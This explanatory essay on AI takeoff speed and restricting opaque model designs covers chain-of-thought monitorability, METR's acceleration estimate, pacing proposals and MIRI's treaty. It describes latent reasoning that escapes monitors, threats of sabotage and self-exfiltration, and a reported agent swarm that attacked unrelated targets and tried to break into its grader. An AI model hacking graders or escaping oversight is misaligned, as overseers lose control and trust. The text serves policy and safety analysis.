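# Should AI Takeoff Be Slowed, and Should Opaque AI Designs Be Restricted?

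## What a slow takeoff is, and why model design matters to it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years and has large, visible effects before the most capable systems exist. A fast one might last months, days or less. Some researchers and officials want governments to make takeoff slower than competition between companies would make it. Some of them would also restrict model designs that let an AI work through a long problem without writing down anything a person could read.

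People can hold either view without the other. Someone may want a slower takeoff and have no opinion on model design, or may accept rapid progress as long as people can still read the models' reasoning.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is easily confused with timelines. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses "timelines" for when advanced AI might arrive and "takeoff speed" for what happens afterwards.

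In one hypothetical world, nothing close to human-level AI exists until 2045, when a laboratory builds it. Three months later, the same laboratory has a system far beyond any human. In another, human-level AI arrives in 2028 and improves steadily for ten years, reaching the same level in 2038. The first world has long timelines and a fast takeoff, while the second has short timelines and a slow takeoff. The second world gets the most powerful systems seven years sooner. However, its inhabitants have a decade alongside AI that is strong but not yet overwhelming, in which they can study it and change their laws. Some people would accept that trade. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post that reconstructs the thinking of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, includes the premise that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

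The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by AI Impacts, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Later debate settled on a more precise, economic definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is nearer to the recent norm, doubling takes about 23 years. A "slow" takeoff by Christiano's definition would therefore still be the fastest economic change in history, and Bostrom would have called it moderate. The blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still terrifying. The post reports the researcher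 Tom Davidson's estimate that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by the order of events, without giving dates. He was forecasting a slow takeoff, not recommending one. He expected it because a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. If the slightly worse AI is nearly as useful, it will affect the economy before the best AI exists. Christiano therefore concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner.

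Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, called that phrasing "disingenuous" in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact later, measured from today. It comes "sooner" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two camps disagree about when that is. In his view, a fair graph would show the slow curve starting to rise a little before the fast curve peaks, and reaching its own peak afterwards.

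Raemon (2024) objected to the word "slow" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that needs more calendar time, but Christiano's kind might need less, since developers would be using AI to improve AI throughout and not only at the end. Policymakers might also hear the term and conclude that they had decades, Raemon worried. The post's preferred terms were "smooth" and "sharp", but the old label has survived.

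Beyond terminology, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a slightly less capable AI would have only a slightly smaller effect on the world. Yudkowsky thinks its effect could be much smaller. He notes that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet, and that a nuclear pile dies down when each neutron yields 0.999 new ones but runs away at 1.001. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it. On runaway improvement, he replied that AI will be only about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them. The first doubling of research speed might then take a year, the next six months, and the next three. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a takeoff within hours, but it also describes a slow takeoff that ends fast. According to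 the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky also rejected economic output as a measure of takeoff speed. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI out of most of the economy, so growth would stay near its usual rate until a sufficiently capable system killed everyone. Christiano's definition would correctly class this as a fast takeoff, but nobody watching the growth figures would get any warning. A government that wants time to react needs to track both how quickly AI improves and how quickly its effects spread, which the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* calls capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff.

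### How a language model reasons in writing

Watching capabilities is partly a matter of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and here the design of the model comes in.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text draws in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then goes through further arithmetic on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all leading AI systems use it.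 A model's architecture is the layout of its computation, which developers fix before training, and is distinct from its size, its data and its training goals.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from companies, universities and government, points out that this layout forces any sufficiently long chain of steps to go through text. The text a model writes for itself while it works on a problem, before it answers, is called its chain of thought. During a pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom again only as a written token. A pass can therefore do an enormous amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

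A warehouse receives 17 crates of 24 bottles, loses 58 bottles to breakage and packs the rest in boxes of 7. To find how many boxes it fills, we multiply 17 by 24 to get 408, subtract 58 to get 350, and divide by 7 to get 50. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. A model that reasons in writing writes "408", which then becomes part of its input. Because the number is available at the bottom layer, the model can use all its layers for the subtraction. It then writes "350" and uses that for the division. If it had written 418 by mistake, a person reading along, or a second program monitoring the model, could point to the line with the error.

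If the same model is told to answer at once, it has to complete all three steps before it writes the first digit. Capable models can do this with short sums. But suppose each step uses ten layers and the model has sixty. One pass then has room for six dependent steps, too few for a calculation that needs three hundred. Real models don't divide their layers this neatly, but there is still a limit to how many dependent steps they can do in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this limit to a branch of mathematics that studies how many steps a computation needs when any number of processors can work in parallel. If widely held conjectures are true, there are problems, including one type of planning under uncertainty, that no shallow computation of reasonable size can solve.

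The ceiling matters for safety because of planning. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the gravest things an AI might do, such as sabotage or copying itself out of a company's computers, require planning ahead and avoiding detection. If such planning is too long for one pass, some of it must appear in the chain of thought. They note that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and that the transformer's design guarantees only that text exists, not that people can understand it or that it contains the incriminating part. In practice the text is mostly readable because models first learn from human writing and keep using words roughly as people do.

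### Designs that carry reasoning out of the text

Everything in that argument depends on the written token being the only way back down. Developers can build other ways.

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers and never writes as text. Critics often call it "neuralese". In Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, the model ends each thinking step by feeding its final list of numbers back into the bottom of the stack instead of picking a token. It repeats this until it is ready to write its answer. In the warehouse sum, the reader would see only "50", and something equivalent to "408" and "350" would sit among the internal numbers. Latent reasoning appeals to developers because such a list can hold far more than one word can. Despite the nickname, it is not settled that this reasoning is unreadable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that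 researchers may be able to translate some of these internal states into words, though their calculations assume that nobody can.

A looped transformer is a milder change. The model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next token, a design also called recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about model architecture, describes a small open model called Nanbeige4.2-3B that runs through its 22 layers twice, giving each token 44 layers of computation. Another model, ByteDance's Ouro, runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Looping saves memory because each round reuses the same weights. In one study Raschka cites, it also reduced training computation by roughly 7 to 18% for the same quality. In some looped models, the number of rounds can vary. For example, whoever runs one 2025 research model can choose 8, 32 or 64 rounds.

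A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and it must still write each token before starting on the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a model that runs 60 layers twice can have much the same depth as an ordinary model that runs 120 layers once. Looping adds computation between one piece of readable text and the next, but it doesn't remove the text as latent reasoning does. The table applies this way of counting depth to a hypothetical 60-layer model that thinks for 1,000 steps.

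| Design | What carries a result from one thinking step to the next | Longest run of layers without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A written token | 60 |
| Looped transformer, two rounds per token | A written token | 120 |
| Latent reasoning | A list of internal numbers | 60,000 |

This longest run is called opaque serial depth. Two rounds of looping double it, while latent reasoning multiplies it by the length of the thinking. But with enough rounds, a looped model could also become very deep. This is why some researchers were alarmed and others unconcerned when the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra uses looping, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

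A model that writes readable text may also pass information through other channels. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, writes ordinary tokens but blends each one with the last internal state before feeding it back, so its chain of opaque computation keeps growing as it writes. The chain also grows if a model can store internal states in a memory and read them later, or if many copies of a model exchange such states. Sheffield and colleagues count all of these as long opaque chains. By contrast, a team of models that write to each other in ordinary language is, by their measure, no more opaque than a single pass of one model.

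### Four things a government might limit

A government that wanted to slow the takeoff, or to keep models readable, could restrict computing power, capability, research or architecture. Suppose a company plans to train a looped model on 100,000 chips and then set it to work on AI research. Under a limit on computing power, officials count the chips. Under a capability limit, they test what the finished model can do. Under a research limit, they decide whether the company may run the experiments or hand its research to an AI. Under an architecture restriction, they check only whether the model is looped.

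Computing power is physical, so officials can count it, but it is only one source of progress. In a 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Tom Davidson cited estimates that the computation behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the chips under a fixed cap would do the work of ten times as many after two and a half years. Davidson also saw a real possibility that AI able to do all the work of AI researchers would speed up software progress tenfold, which would shorten the two and a half years to three months. His strongest reason for doubt was that testing new ideas takes large experiments, which need chips, so a cap on computing power would still slow progress somewhat.

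A capability limit targets the danger directly, whatever produced it. Its weakness is that testing can't happen until a model exists. Davidson wanted companies to check regularly whether their systems could do difficult AI research unaided, and to have protections in place by the time the systems could.

Research is the hardest of the four to observe. Many improvements need little computation because they come from people thinking of better ways to prompt, fine-tune or equip an existing model. Limits on research can also make a takeoff more sudden. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people at first refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing.

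An architecture restriction forbids or limits a class of model design, whatever a particular model does. Officials can apply it before training starts, because Sheffield and colleagues' measure requires only the architecture, the training plan and the intended manner of use. But the restriction does not limit how capable models become. A standard transformer with a fully legible chain of thought might improve very quickly given unlimited chips, which would be a fast takeoff. A slow takeoff with unreadable models is equally possible. Anyone who supports design restrictions as part of slowing takeoff therefore needs a further argument that connects the two.

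The remaining questions are whether governments should make a slow takeoff their goal and, if so, whether that goal justifies limits on how developers design their models.

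## The case for making a slower takeoff a policy goal

Supporters of a deliberately slower takeoff fear that AI will soon improve much faster than the safety research, laws and institutions meant to keep it in check. Most of the proposals below would let development continue, and some would hardly slow it today. All of the proposals are based on a prediction about what will happen once AI does most AI research.

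### How AI research could speed itself up

Davidson set out the mechanism in a 2023 talk at Anthropic, when AI was giving its developers only minor help. A company that had just trained an AI able to do all its researchers' work would still have the training chips and could use them to run copies. In his illustrative calculation, those chips could perform 40 million forward passes a second. Even if the AI were inefficient and needed a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's thought, the company would gain the equivalent of 40,000 researchers working around the clock. At the time of the talk, the AI laboratories had hundreds of people advancing their best systems.

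More researchers don't necessarily bring faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. In an example from Davidson, one AI writes three research papers in three months, which together double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can now run two AIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AIs finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Research accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before. Data on image-recognition software put real research very close to that threshold, slightly on the accelerating side, though Davidson warned that the data were noisy and might not apply to other kinds of AI.

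Davidson thought abundant AI researchers might find ways around the need for large experiments. They could catch mistakes before an experiment started, stop hopeless runs early and do more of the testing at small scale. OpenAI had already predicted the performance of one of its GPT models from runs that used a ten-thousandth of the computation. On the most sceptical view he described, no amount of labour could speed up progress by more than a factor of two or three. At the tenfold pace Davidson considered possible, one year would bring a jump almost as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took OpenAI from 2019 to 2023.

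### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was evidence about the early part of this process. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on November 5. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

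Outsiders can see part of the evidence, an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress in one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier figure from Anthropic was 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models the company had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

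Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR also had doubts about its own index. It may overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

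The more serious limitation is that outsiders can't check most of the work. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and computing credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

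We would expect to see a doubling on the way to a tenfold speed-up, but we would also see one if the sceptics were right that the speed-up cannot exceed two or three times. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident.

Davidson proposed in 2023 that a company should pause if AI doubled the pace of its software progress and the company lacked protections that included outside approval of its most consequential decisions and security strong enough to keep out a hostile state. METR measured all progress, not only software. But if software used to supply half of the total, as Davidson guessed, and computing power still supplies the same amount as before, then software must be moving about three times as fast for total progress to double. On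 those rough assumptions, Anthropic has passed the point where Davidson's proposal would call for a pause unless the company had those protections.

### What a slower pace would buy

The central argument for a slower takeoff is that safety research needs time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that if developers never have enough time to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, some generation eventually will. In his view, people who accept that this could happen but still reject any restraint are planning to die in the cases where restraint was necessary.

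Some of this work has to happen in sequence. Researchers notice a fault in one model, look for the cause, change the training and then find out whether the next model still has the fault. Suppose an outside team needs six months to evaluate a model. At the old pace, the company makes half a year of progress in that time. If research runs ten times faster, the company makes five years of progress, and the team's report describes a system that is long out of date. At the rate of software improvement that Davidson cited, about 2.5-fold a year, five years of progress makes training roughly a hundred times as efficient. To keep the gap at six months of progress, the team would have to finish in 18 days.

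One objection is that AI can speed up the evaluation too. Carlsmith expects AI to do much or all of the safety research, and thinks this is essential because human researchers are too few and too slow. The gap grows only if some safety work speeds up less than everything else, so the argument depends on that. I think this is probably where the case is strongest, because METR measured the doubling on tasks that are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether an AI can be trusted, especially if the AIs doing the checking may not be trustworthy either.

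A slower takeoff would also give people more time to act on warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That leaves people 6 to 12 months to act on the warning, or 18 to 36 days if progress were ten times faster. The argument assumes that weaker models will misbehave first, and in ways that people recognise.

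Legislatures are slower than evaluators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts their slowness with the pace of AI, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If progress became ten times faster, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Some legislators also doubt that they can keep up. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI called on AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Davidson's version of the argument holds even if the technology is perfectly safe. He thought the whole world should have a say in whether the move to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, takes one year or ten.

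A fast takeoff could also concentrate power by magnifying small leads. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Davidson worried that a company could solve every safety problem and then use its obedient superintelligence to stage a coup in a large country. He pointed out that this should trouble even people who don't fear AI escaping control. Rivals would also find it hard to judge who was ahead, since they can estimate how many chips the others have but can't see their software. A company that suspects it is losing has less reason to be careful.

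Slowing down could make the concentration of power worse. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it tends to put control of AI into fewer hands. A slower takeoff spreads power only if whoever enforces the limit doesn't gain the dominance that the leading AI developer would have had.

### Why time near the end is worth more

Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability, if spent on safety, could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not deceive people in any significant way or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

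Extra time could also be more useful late in AI development, because AI could help with safety research. In 2023, only a small number of people did this research. AI at the level of the best human researchers could do millions of years of work in a single year, if it is trustworthy enough to use. Carlsmith also expects that governments could become far more willing to act once AI starts to transform daily life.

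Without intervention, however, this valuable period would also be the shortest. If each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the last, developers will replace the models most worth studying soonest. No one will know for certain when the period has begun, either. Carlsmith therefore proposes building the ability to slow AI development early and deciding later how much to use it.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

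About 1,200 employees of AI companies took the same approach in July 2026 when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they sought government help because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

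OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

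On November 30 he followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. The law would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks when they began training such a model, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each of these companies.

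The most novel part is a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using that model to advance the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. With a 90-day wait, a new model could help build its successor at most about four times a year, however fast the research goes. With a 60-day wait, the limit would be six. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow 26.

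The wait would do little to slow the progress a company makes with its existing models, which could keep working throughout. To address that progress, Amodei would have regulators block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the levels for an agency to set, so it is impossible to say how much his plan would slow AI.

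Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice in such a close race, but it is short compared with the year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk. METR was also measuring a doubling of Anthropic's pace in the same weeks that he published his first essay calling for a slowdown. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing. The motive matters less than the limit on voluntary delays, which can only last as long as a company's lead.

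Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes developers can do this. He also asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause if every country joined it.

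### Plan A's route to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a much longer slowdown. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions and every other country pursues its own interests. The fullest explanation of its timing is in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text.

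In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI together. They track down nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise at the same time and the same rate. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans.

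Most of the time the plan gains goes to this stage, in which enormous numbers of these AIs work on how to make a superintelligence safe. The plan relies on confinement rather than on the AIs' loyalty. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these AIs do. Such measures would fail against a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet. The blog allots about ten years to this stage, although in the scenario the work is finished by around 2040. The two countries then let AI they have come to trust guard the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. The last date is partly a storytelling choice, and the blog would give the trusted AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure.

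The authors give several reasons not to stretch the earlier stages over fifty years. Agreements between rivals break down, as the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia did. China might have hidden some chips, and the authors estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of the country's chips could reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on hardware that inspectors can't find. The blogger adds that war, engineered pandemics and other dangers continue while the world waits for AI that might help with them.

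Plan A is therefore an attempt to go as fast as safety allows, and its supporters expect it to feel fast. In the scenario, AI is curing cancer by 2035 and economies are growing by more than 10% a year, sometimes by more than 100%. The scenario is weak evidence that governments would choose this path, because it assumes that the US will act wisely. It does offer a reason for China to consent, which is that a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie.

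### Whether rivals would slow down together

Carlsmith separates whether a slower pace would be good from whether anyone can achieve it. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI back a good deal. He is comparatively hopeful about rules within one country, since governments already require detailed proof of safety for nuclear power and commercial flight. No authority exists that could impose such rules between countries, and he isn't sure one should exist.

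Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how bad the incentives are. They often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his counterexample, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if both go slowly.

When the rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, because coming first lowers the risk and gives you the world you prefer if humanity survives. Waiting can be better when the rival waits. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival in a world led by your country has a value of 1, rushing is then worth 0.5 on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. Waiting is therefore better if you value a shared world at more than about 0.56. If a shared world is halfway in value between one led by you and one led by your rival,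 waiting is better unless you rate the rival's world below about 0.11, which is hardly better than extinction.

With numbers like these, the outcome is stable whether both countries rush or both wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each side's choice then depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, so a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat may bring about the race it fears. Verification helps because it lets each side see that the other is waiting.

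The example fails if one side doesn't believe the 50% figure. A government that sees little danger in AI will rush no matter what the other does, and may refuse even an agreement that binds both, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The first official responses to Amodei's September essay were of this kind. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. By the time of the second essay, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government had agreed to limit its own pace.

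## The case for stopping general AI and allowing only limited kinds

Some researchers think companies should stop building more capable general AI, not just build it more slowly, as they would under Amodei's proposals and Plan A. These researchers want governments to permit only systems too weak, too narrow or too passive to take control from people. The two most detailed proposals, both from 2025, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Both proposals have this aim, but Aguirre would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI would.

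### What MIRI's draft agreement would halt

The premise, from MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft agreement for the United States and China to lead. The agreement would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems, which might take decades.

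The central rule would limit the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that chips perform in training a model. Nobody could start a training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep offering their existing models, but could give them no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

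These limits are lower than they may sound. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in mid-2025, used about three times as much training computation as the agreement would allow. The authors would have preferred a capability limit, but nobody can apply one before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the limit low because they expect some improvements in methods to happen despite the agreement. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

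Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

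Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster just under the limit would be a slow way to break the ban. A hidden cluster of 100 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For the smaller sites, they rely on sales records, informants who would receive asylum, and up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country.

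### Why the agreement restricts research

With the methods of 2025, those hidden chips would produce a model weaker than the best of that year. But better methods would weaken this limit, as they would any cap on computing power. The draft cites an estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁴, and anyone with 16 chips could train the forbidden model in a week. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that efficiency may improve 60-fold a year for developers catching up with existing models. The same gain would then take less than 14 months.

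The agreement would therefore ban research into better ways of training general AI, into training on scattered chips, and into more efficient AI chips. It would also ban teaching or publishing such work, though that ban would face legal challenges in some countries. A technical body would keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on that list.

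This list covers architectures, so it amounts to a very strict restriction on them. A developer could not train a looped or latent-reasoning model at that scale until the body had approved the design. The authors propose this because they want inspectors to treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that somebody has done forbidden research. That reason is unrelated to readability, so a new design with perfectly readable reasoning would raise the same suspicion.

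Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor AI researchers as well as chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these staff, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs is a precedent. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

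Not every country would join. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two stopped together but ignored everyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and rented computing could hold outsiders back. If a country went ahead anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disable its data centres.

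The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could advance AI research much. That assumption now looks weak, because by October 2026 METR was attributing most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to the use of AI. If that is right, models already in use can do some of the research that the agreement forbids. Inspectors would have to check what people ask models to do, as well as whether chips are training new ones, and the authors expected such controls to be more invasive. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the proposal in July, claiming it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that claim is harder to believe now than it was in 2025.

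### Why readable reasoning would not be enough for MIRI

Scher and colleagues think the problem is deep learning itself, the method behind all leading AI. An automatic process, rather than an engineer, sets a deep-learning model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can find a goal among those numbers or put one there by hand. When a model lies, its developers have no faulty line of code to correct, as they might in ordinary software, but they can train it further and check whether it lies less in tests.

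If this is the problem, a readable chain of thought solves only part of it. Suppose a model writes that it will hide a mistake, and its supervisor catches this. The developer then trains the model until such sentences stop appearing, but can't be sure whether the training has removed the habit of hiding mistakes or only the habit of writing about it. A chain of thought with no warning signs leaves a similar doubt. It shows how the model reasoned about one task, but the model might behave differently if it had real power, and no safe test can reproduce that situation.

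One objection is that overseers can learn a great deal while models are still too weak to do lasting harm. If each generation writes fewer plans to deceive in text that people can read, that is some evidence that the training works. Scher and colleagues answer that the hardest problems will probably appear only in AI so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Developers have not yet solved the easier problems, since current models still lie and cheat on tests despite efforts to stop them, but this doesn't show that the problems can't be solved with deep learning.

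The case for a halt doesn't need to go that far. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who shares that standard would want strong evidence of safety before development continues, and a readable chain of thought does not yet provide it.

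### Aguirre's tools and the zone they stay out of

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable but does only one thing. A system that only answers questions, but does so well on every subject, is general and capable without being autonomous.

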